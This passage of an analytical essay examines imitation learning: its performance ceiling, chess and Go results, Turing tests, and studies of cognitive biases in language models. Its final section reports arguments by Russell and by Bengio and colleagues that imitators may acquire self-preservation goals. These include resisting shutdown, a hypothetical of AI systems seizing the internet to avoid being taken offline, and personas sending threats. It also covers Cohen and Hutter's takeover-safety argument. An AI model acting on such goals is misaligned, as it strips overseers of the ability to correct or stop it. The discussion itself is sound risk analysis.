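People who regard human errors as sensible ways to save effort may reject the second premise. But even if they are right about humans, the best program depends on the machine that runs it. In the earlier anchoring example, a person who lost 3 points for each step of adjustment did best to stop after three steps, still 4 units from the best estimate. A computer that lost only 0.01 points per step should take 11 steps and finish within 0.02 units of the best estimate, but if it were trained to copy the person's answers, it would still be 4 units off.

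### What imitation learning optimises

Imitation learning trains a machine to reproduce recorded human behaviour. For each recorded situation, the machine assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the action the person took. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the machine gave to the recorded action. The error is zero if q is 1 for every recorded action, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero.

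Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly and 40% give the same wrong answer. If the machine gives the right answer with probability q, its average error is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

| Probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

The minimum is where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6. By this measure, a machine that is right 90% of the time does worse than one that tosses a coin. The formula does not include which answer is correct, so training can favour the correct answer only to the extent that people gave it.

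Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what happens when many people supply the examples. They assume unlimited data, and they assume that each of k people is equally likely to have acted in any given situation. The best imitator then has a policy that is the plain average of theirs:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)],

where x is the situation, y the action, and f₁ to f_k are the policies of the k people. Its expected reward is the average of their expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. If three players would score 50, 60 and 70 points on a set of chess problems, a perfect copy of all three scores 60. An engineer who keeps only the best player's examples raises the ceiling to 70 but does not remove it.

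The assumption of equal shares matters because, if strong players supplied most of the examples for the problems they were good at, the copy might do better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility but do not analyse it.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

The ceiling applies to a machine that gives each answer as often as people do. Engineers can instead make it always give the most common answer, but whether that helps depends on what kinds of mistakes people make.

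Suppose 60% of people answer a five-option question correctly and the rest divide evenly among the four wrong answers. A machine that copies people by giving each answer as often as they do will be right 60% of the time. If it instead always gives the most common answer, it will be right every time, provided it has seen enough people's answers to know which is most common. With only 25 recorded answers per question, it would be right on more than 99% of such questions.

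Suppose that 60% of people give the same wrong answer to a question because they share a misconception, and the other 40% answer correctly. A machine that samples from people's answers will be right 40% of the time, while one that always gives the most common answer will always be wrong.

Developers can move gradually from sampling answers to choosing the most common one by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 keeps the human proportions, and lower temperatures favour the most common answers.

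| Temperature | Right answers, scattered errors | Right answers, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Most real sets of questions would contain both kinds. If a fraction s of them involve a shared misconception, the sampling machine scores 0.6 − 0.2s and the machine that gives the most common answer scores 1 − s. The second machine therefore does better as long as s is less than half. With s = 0.2, it scores 80% and the sampling machine scores 56%. But on every question the second machine gets wrong, most people would give the same wrong answer, so a human checker would probably approve that answer.

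In the experiments on human choice, many people made the same errors. A machine that gave the most common response to Tversky and Kahneman's gambles would lose the $10 every time, whereas people lost it 73% of the time. It would also reverse its choice in the disease problem whenever the description changed from lives saved to deaths, as the majority's choice did. How far existing language models behave this way has to be measured.

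### A chess model that outplayed its examples

Gaps in people's knowledge produce scattered errors, as long as different people have different gaps. Suppose one chess player always finds the best move in the opening but picks at random among ten moves in the endgame, and another does the reverse. If half the positions are openings and half are endgames, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. In either kind of position, the average of their policies gives the best move a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and each of the other nine moves 0.05. A machine that samples from this average does no better than either player, but one that always picks the most likely move finds the best move every time.

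Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature produces an improvement in such cases, then tested for it in chess. They trained models of 50 million parameters on games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, to predict the next character in the written record of the moves. The training data did not include the board, the rules or any indication of which players were good. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

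With the temperature at 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player can play reasonably well for most of a game and lose it with one blunder. Weak players tend to blunder in different positions, so a majority vote among them usually avoids any one player's mistake.

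The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added. In support, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the data sets with higher rating limits. This evidence is thin because it comes from only three data sets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where few positions occur twice. But it fits the worked case, in which voting stops helping once the remaining errors are shared.

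Zhang and colleagues found that low temperatures also improved several language models' answers in a reading-comprehension test. They attribute the effect to the removal of errors, and say they have no evidence that low temperatures let a model find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Learning from who wins

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, reported training a Go program without human examples. Their earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had first learned to predict expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) justified leaving out the first stage on the grounds that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the technical paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, adds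 that even reliable human data may limit how well a system can perform.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and the rules of the game. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search program uses those outputs to explore 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the actual winner. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats. The program played 4.9 million games in three days.

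For comparison, the team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games from an online Go server. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, while the self-taught one predicted 49.0%. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

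The self-taught player also learned things in an unusual order. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to favour previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn almost at once.

The games on the server were by amateurs, so a network that had learned from professionals might have played better in this comparison. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used much the same method, but it started from human games and also used features that its designers had written by hand, so the score does not isolate the effect of the human games.

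Stronger play sometimes matched human play more closely. The larger network predicted 51.3% of professional moves, slightly more than the smaller self-taught one. Professionals choose many of their moves because they are good, so any strong player will often choose the same ones. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that, of two networks with the same design, the one that better predicted human moves played worse.

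*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) described AlphaZero, a more general version of the method that learned chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. According to Zhang and colleagues, AlphaZero far surpassed earlier champion chess programs such as Stockfish. Their own models, which learned only from people's moves, levelled off at a rating of around 1500, below the weakest Stockfish setting they played against.

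### Passing for human

A machine can also become more like a person without becoming more capable. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had human judges exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time and then identify the person. With suitable instructions, three current systems passed as the human at least half the time, so the judges did no better than chance and in some cases did worse. Jones and Bergen, who had reported similar results in 2025, concluded that these systems can imitate people well in short conversations, but questioned how well the test measures intelligence.

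Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, point out that the systems passed only when researchers gave them an elaborate prompt telling them how to behave. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so a system that fails without the prompt and passes with it has the same underlying knowledge both times and has changed only how it presents itself.

Segersven and Henttonen then ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. To reduce their own influence, they gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own prompt. In 36 games, the judges identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times.

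The judges' score, calculated by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the number of games, was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few games, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36, so the study could have missed a moderate ability to tell human from machine. The study is better evidence of how the judges went wrong. The 58 times they relied mainly on style of language, they were wrong more often than right, with a score of −0.35. One judge cited a missing comma and colloquial word forms. The 24 times they probed the known limitations of language models, they scored 0.29, although this was not quite significantly different from chance.

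The software also told the model to use roughly as many words as the human respondent. Missing commas, slang and short answers help a machine pass as human, but they don't improve its advice. Segersven and Arminen found the reverse problem in an earlier test among rock climbers. Their model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear, which would matter little to someone who wanted to know how to tie a knot.

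Segersven and Henttonen argue that passing the test takes real competence, because it requires conversing like a member of a community, which people normally learn by living in it for a long time. That seems right, and it explains why machines failed for so long. But this is only one kind of competence, and a machine can have it and still accept a gamble it should refuse.

### What can be said for imitation

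Imitation produced the general-purpose AI systems now in use. Large language models get most of their breadth from learning to predict human writing on many subjects. The alternative used in Go needs a complete set of rules, a fast way to simulate play and an undisputed winner. Nobody can supply these for a letter of condolence, but human examples show roughly what a good one looks like. Imitation therefore has a considerable advantage when objectives are hard to define.

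This strongly supports imitation as a starting point, but the argument set out in premises is about the target. After imitation, developers now also train language models on problems with checkable outcomes, such as mathematics questions with known answers and programs that must pass a set of tests. One example is the standard method that De Sabbata and colleagues used as a comparison, which rewards only correct answers.

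Checking answers can correct errors that voting makes worse. On the question where 60% of people share a misconception, a model that has learned to answer as people do will get about four in ten attempts right. A checker accepts the correct attempts and rejects the rest, whatever the majority believes. Training the model further on the accepted attempts makes it more likely to answer correctly next time. Repeating this process can make a model better than the people it learned from, as learning from wins and losses did in Go.

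The same example shows why imitation is still useful as a first stage. Checking works only if the model sometimes produces a right answer. If it is right once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of including a success, and a thousand will almost certainly include one. A program that typed random characters would practically never write a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because somebody wins every game of Go, even when both players move at random.

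Outcome training is much harder to apply when nobody can check the answer, or when checking it takes decades. No program can verify advice on whether to change careers the way it can verify arithmetic. For such questions, developers still depend heavily on human examples and human judgements of quality, which can reintroduce errors that people share.

Another defence of imitation is that machines have to work among people. A self-driving car that joined a motorway at the mathematically ideal moment might alarm drivers who expected it to wait, so behaving well can partly mean behaving as people expect. But a machine can take account of human habits without adopting all of them, just as a careful driver watches for people who run red lights without running them too. Some researchers also argue that imitation is safer, because a copy of a person might share human goals, but safety is a separate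 question from how well the machine decides.

Human methods can also make a machine easier to understand. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi discuss tallying, a rule that counts the points in favour of each option and picks the one with the most. Someone choosing between two flats might compare price, size and distance from work, giving each the same weight. If one flat is better on every point, a more elaborate weighting would not change the answer. Tallying works well in many settings, and its reasoning is easy to follow. An engineer can adopt it for these reasons without copying human mistakes, such as miscounting or forgetting to check the price.

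The argument that human likeness builds trust is weaker. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that people sometimes place more trust in a more humanlike machine, but that imitating human fallibility can make a machine seem untrustworthy. They add that a human appearance improves people's impressions of a machine, but that it is uncertain whether humanlike thinking does too. More trust is a benefit only when the machine deserves it, and the Finnish judges were poor at telling from a humanlike manner even whether they were talking to a human. They did worst when they relied on style of language.

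## Do language models reproduce human errors of judgement?

Researchers give language models the kinds of problems that psychologists give people, to find out how many human errors the models reproduce. Current models make some human errors, avoid many of the famous ones, and make some mistakes that people don't usually make.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' answers into rational ones, human-like errors, and answers that are neither. Many tests count only the human-like errors, which can mislead. For example, if two models each answer 100 problems and make the usual human error on 20, both have a human-bias rate of 20%. But the first might get the remaining 80 right, while the second gets only 30 right and makes a different mistake on the other 50.

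### Anchoring, framing and extra thinking

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, collected 12,350 responses from seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The test had 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in two versions with the same relevant information, one of which added a manipulation such as an irrelevant number. The models answered each version ten times on a scale of 7 or 11 points. The bias score is

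s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of points on the scale, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. On an 11-point scale, a shift of two points towards the human error scores 0.2.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay too close to a number they have just seen | +0.16 |
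| Framing | Take more risks when outcomes are described as losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.59 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Escalation of commitment | Put more into a failing project because of past investment | −0.07 |
| Availability | Judge events likelier if examples come easily to mind | −0.04 |

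Each bias was tested with only five problems, so only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable. The models made the human error on anchoring. Framing changed their answers in the opposite direction from people's, which is still an error, since a consistent agent's answers would not change at all. Some of the loss-aversion answers may have been correct because, as Kraishan points out, an agent that maximised expected money would produce the same pattern.

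No model's bias fell reliably as it used more reasoning tokens, and the reasoning models scored no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. But the test covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths, since Claude averaged only 620 tokens when allowed 8,192 and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, but only by about a tenth, and that reduction could have been due to chance.

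In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and collected about 26,000 responses in the main stage. To test for anchoring, Jhang had the models estimate factual quantities after seeing a number described as randomly generated. Jhang's index is 0 if the number makes no difference and 1 if the estimate moves fully in proportion to it. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 scored low. However, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini already knew many of the true answers, and an anchor has little effect on an estimate when the answer is known. Kraishan tested management decisions, where there was no fact to recall, which may be why every model showed anchoring there.

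The models' direct answers were very close to correct on problems that involve base rates, meaning how common something is before any evidence comes in. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a person who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having the disease. People often neglect the 1% and give a much higher figure. Jhang wrote new scenarios with numbers like these to test the models.

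People who learn how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini showed the opposite tendency when Jhang revealed an outcome and told them to ignore it. They gave that outcome a slightly lower probability than they had without knowing it. They may have been overcorrecting, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

### Questions the models have seen before

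The main difficulty with all such tests is that models learn from text that includes the classic questions and decades of discussion of them. A correct answer or a human-like error may therefore come from memory, because textbooks print both the correct answer and the wrong one that most people give.

The best-known example is the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

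Researchers rewrite the questions to control for familiarity. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test Jev, a specialised model that selects from a list of options and returns probabilities instead of writing text. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original conjunction problem. On an adapted version that tested the same rule, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. In a further 15,000 responses to 30 conjunction problems, Jev broke the rule 54% of the time.

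Memory is a natural explanation, but rewording a question can also make it harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Jev's accuracy on the 30 problems varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers, so the adapted version may have been one of the harder versions.

The study also shows that a test can miss a lot if it records only the chosen answer. In the disease problem, Jev chose the certain option 100% of the time when the description mentioned gains and 97% when it mentioned losses, a far smaller drop than people show. But under the loss description, the probability Jev gave the risky option rose by 34 percentage points in the original problem and fell by 11 points in a rewritten version.

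General-purpose models do better on conjunctions. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never broke the conjunction rule on 50 English items, and the worst of the five models broke it 10% of the time. Jhang also cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. The *OptimismBench* models went wrong 28% to 33% of the time on a less famous requirement, that a probability should move in the right direction as a quantity in the question increases. They may do better on the conjunction rule because it is more familiar, but the second test may also be harder.

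Jhang used new character sketches and put each statement to the model in a separate call, so that the model could not recognise the test by comparing them. One sketch describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that he drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. On average, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini (in its higher reasoning setting) correctly rated such combinations less likely than the unlikely part alone. When given the statements together, all three models were 2 to 3 percentage points better at following the rule that a combination cannot be more likely than either of its parts.

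Another way round the problem is to check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, which requires neither a famous question nor an answer key. Suppose a model puts the chance of a strike at 50%, and the chance that a project will be late at 80% if there is a strike and 20% if there isn't. It should then put the overall chance of the project being late at 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this test, and the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points respectively.

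Other models were less consistent, in two ways. The errors of GLM, a Chinese model, scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the error. Gemini's errors went in the same direction each time, by the equivalent of about 7 percentage points when the probability was near 50%, so asking again would not help. People also make both random and systematic errors, but a model can have a systematic bias that psychologists have not catalogued.

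### Choosing between gambles

Recent models usually take whichever gamble has the higher average payoff. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often several models chose a gamble over a sure amount:

| Model | Gamble worth more on average | Gamble worth less | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
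| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 83% | 54% | 57% |

When the two were equal, the four newer models usually took the sure amount, so they retain some of people's caution.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, valued simple gambles very differently from people. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), it valued a 50% chance of winning $100 at $50 and a 5% chance of winning $100 at $5, which are the expected values. The median person had valued them at $36 and $14, in line with prospect theory. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless told otherwise, and show little loss aversion.

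For sums this small, maximising the average payoff is close to what expected utility theory recommends. It would be poor advice for Bernoulli's very poor man with the lottery ticket. A model that applies the same rule to $100 and to a person's life savings avoids the biases that prospect theory describes, but it doesn't account for how much the money matters to that person.

Language models appear to choose more like humans when there is nothing to calculate. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on about 140,000 choices between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Some prompts framed the purchase as a pleasure, for example as a treat after a small reward, and others as a practical matter. The average model chose the premium product more than twice as often under the pleasure framing, and neither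 larger size nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

Sun and colleagues were testing the theory that people make this shift because the pleasure framing makes them care less about price and more about quality. They varied price and quality slightly to see whether the same was true of ten of the models. Price mattered less and quality mattered more in only 26% of the combinations of model and framing, so similar choices did not usually come from weighing the options in a similar way. It is also debatable whether the shift is an error, since someone who asks for help buying a treat may well want the nicer jam.

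### Do a model's choices fit one utility function?

A model can avoid every named bias and still have preferences that conflict. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models saw two states at a time, in both orders, and had to choose the one they preferred by answering only "A" or "B".

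The researchers then looked for utilities that would predict the choices. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some randomness, so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time.

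Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), compared with 25% if choices were random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. But the same paper argues that these preferences fail to act as incentives, which makes it harder to call them values.

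*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated a comparison of countries, both with and without a neutral option, and found that the apparent ranking depended on forcing the model to take a side. Forced-choice answers alone can't show whether the model already had a weak preference or the forced choice created one.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea that cycles in a model's preferences are just noise around a single ranking. If they were, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly every task, seven open models broke this condition more often than chance could explain. In one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the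 old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain these circular choices by proposing that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that these rankings reflect the conflicting values of the many people who wrote the training text. That may be true of moral dilemmas, but more than one ranking was also needed to explain several models' answers about which of two American cities has more people, where only one ranking is right.

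The two sets of results are compatible. One ranking can predict most choices even if the exceptions follow a pattern, and Chawla's models were fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters. Asking models for amounts is a stricter test than asking them to choose. If a model says someone would pay $40 for a lamp and $25 for a clock, it should also say they would want $15 to swap the lamp for the clock. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used checks like this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers about what a person wants.

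### Predicting people who make mistakes

A model that makes human errors may still fail to expect them from people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what the humans had chosen.

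Liu and colleagues suspect that the training text is partly to blame, because writers and editors remove mistakes before publishing. People also overestimate how rationally others choose. In a second experiment, models and people inferred what someone liked from that person's choices, and GPT-4o's inferences had a 0.97 correlation with those of the human participants. A model can therefore seem to understand people very well while sharing their mistake about how rational others are. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may predict better.

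*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) shows that a language model can learn to predict human mistakes. To build the model, also called Centaur, the researchers further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than existing psychological models did. As in any imitation learning, reproducing a human bias counted as success.

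Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts human behaviour remarkably well, but disputes that this shows it shares the mechanisms behind that behaviour. In the product experiment, models made human-like choices without attending to price and quality the way people do, which is a reason for this caution.

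Asking an ordinary model to simulate a person can have the opposite effect from the one Liu and colleagues found. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared real people with models that simulated individuals. On the Linda problem, people rated the feminist bank teller 0.95 points more probable than the bank teller. When DeepSeek V4-Flash simulated people, the gap was 2.26 points. The model may have exaggerated the error because it had learned from the literature that people make it.

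### What training adds and removes

Early studies found more human-like errors than recent ones. According to Kraishan's review, Binz and Schulz (2023) found several such errors in GPT-3, including the Linda error, and Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that intuitive errors common in earlier models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) reports that models were often wrong in ways that people were not, and gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions.

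The Linda result no longer holds for the leading models, at least when they answer as themselves. The finding that models make unusual errors has held up better, as the reversed framing effect shows. Many models are still inconsistent, but *Latent Coherence* found little inconsistency in the best two.

Training after the initial imitation stage can add biases as well as remove them. Itzhak and colleagues (2024) found that teaching models to follow instructions strengthened some biases, including the attraction to certainty that may explain the Allais choices. Bini and colleagues saw both effects in 12 models from 2024 and earlier. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and the larger, newer Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave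 it four times. Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computation improved the beliefs, while training on human ratings made the preferences more human. The later results on gambles suggest that this shift towards human preferences has not continued in models trained to reason.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe in their survey that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by standards that differ from their training goals. A model trained only to predict text is doing what it was trained to do when it makes the Linda error where a human writer would have made it. This defence is weaker for current models, because developers also reward them for correct answers to checkable questions. Those rewards may explain why recent models are so good at base-rate problems, which have checkable answers, but still anchor on irrelevant numbers in management decisions,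 which usually don't. To test that explanation, researchers would have to compare copies of the same model trained with and without those rewards.

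## Do machines trained to imitate people acquire human goals?

Machines trained to imitate people might acquire their goals as well as their mistakes in judgement. Better judgement would help a machine pursue those goals but would not correct them, since almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal. Stuart Russell argued at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit on 14 November 2026 that the way developers now build AI is likely to give machines human goals.

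According to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell said that AI researchers tried to create what economists call rational behaviour from the late 1950s until about 2020. They then "started just imitating human beings" by training systems on vast amounts of what people had written and said. The people who produced that material want to be rich, stay alive, find a spouse, win votes and gain power. Russell concluded that machines trained to imitate them will probably have "all of those same objectives".

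This differs from the King Midas problem, in which people specify the wrong objective. Imitation learning scores a machine only on how well it predicts what people did, so if the machine acquires goals of its own, nobody specified them. In an earlier written statement for the US Senate, Russell said that one expects imitation to give language models human-like objectives, "but we cannot determine what those are".

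He illustrated the danger with a scenario that Mint quotes. AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks, and the government loses patience and tries to take them offline. To prevent this, the systems take over the internet. Regaining control would then require shutting down the internet, which would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people.

Russell's two periods are a simplification. AlphaGo learned from human games before 2020, and developers now usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Current systems are therefore not pure imitators, which complicates both his argument and the best reply to it.

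### From copying an action to having an aim

Suppose a machine learns from records of how a woman travels to work. She takes the bus, cycles when the buses are on strike, and calls a taxi when it rains during a strike. The machine could memorise these three rules, or it could learn that she wants to arrive dry and on time. Knowing her goal would also help it predict what she will do when a flood closes the cycle path. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it tends to favour a machine that represents her goal.

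A system can represent a goal without having it, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting anybody dead. But the novelist only writes the murder down, while developers connect language models to email, bank accounts and programming tools, which let the models act on their predictions. If a system predicts that a person would send a threatening email and then sends it, it has done what that person would have done. If it also finds another way to deliver the threat whenever someone blocks it, it has the goal for most practical purposes, whatever is happening inside it.

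It also matters who the goal is meant to benefit. In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, a 2023 talk, Russell distinguished common goals from indexical ones. His example of a common goal is painting a wall, because everyone is happy whoever does the painting. An indexical goal refers to the one who has it, as the word "I" does. For example, Russell wants to drink coffee, and he gains nothing if a robot drinks it.

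| The person's goal | A machine that serves the person | A machine that adopts the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is painted | Paints the wall | Paints the wall |
| I have coffee | Brings the person coffee | Gets coffee for itself |
| I stay alive | Protects the person | Resists being switched off |
| I gain power | Helps the person gain power | Gains power for itself |

A machine that uses reward inference can learn what a person wants without adopting that goal as its own. In the Future of Life Institute's description of Russell's approach, a robot watches someone's morning routine and learns that coffee is important to that person. An imitator instead learns to produce what "I" would say or do next. If the text so far reads "They are going to replace me, so I", most plausible continuations come from people who would mind being replaced. Russell therefore told his audience that "imitation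 learning is not alignment".

Russell's list of human aims is selective. People also want to keep their promises, treat others fairly and protect strangers' children, and a faithful copy would inherit those aims too. Much human writing is by people acting for someone else, such as lawyers, nurses and translators. Developers also train models on examples of a helpful assistant at work. Russell's argument gives good reason to expect some selfish aims among those a model acquires, but it does not establish how strong they would be.

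### Which person does the machine copy?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. A language model learns to continue text by every kind of person in its training data, so the text it receives determines which kind of person, or persona, it imitates. That persona may have goals that nobody mentioned. For example, a model given several pages of a bitter employee's messages may continue with what such an employee would do next, including things the user never asked for. Developers try to evoke a benevolent persona, but they cannot anticipate every context in which people will use the system.

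Bengio and colleagues also argue that a machine that imitates human beings could be more dangerous than they are. A model learns from almost all available text rather than from one person, and it can use software tools and run as many copies that exchange information quickly. A machine with an ordinary human wish to survive might therefore be a serious danger, even if its motives were no worse than a person's.

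A proposed "Scientist AI" would explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions by giving probabilities. Given the sentence "I would never lie to you", an imitator learns to write similar sentences. A Scientist AI would treat it as something a person wrote and estimate how likely it is to be true. Developers could also use the system to estimate the chance that another machine's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high.

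This would remove the step that makes imitation risky, which is going from representing a goal to acting on it. But the Scientist AI is a research plan, and its strongest guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it what happened.

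### Why a good imitator might be safe

Michael Cohen, the second author of the Scientist AI paper, has also written a defence of imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider whether an advanced imitator would take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. Their main argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
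2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. A machine that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so it will probably not do this.

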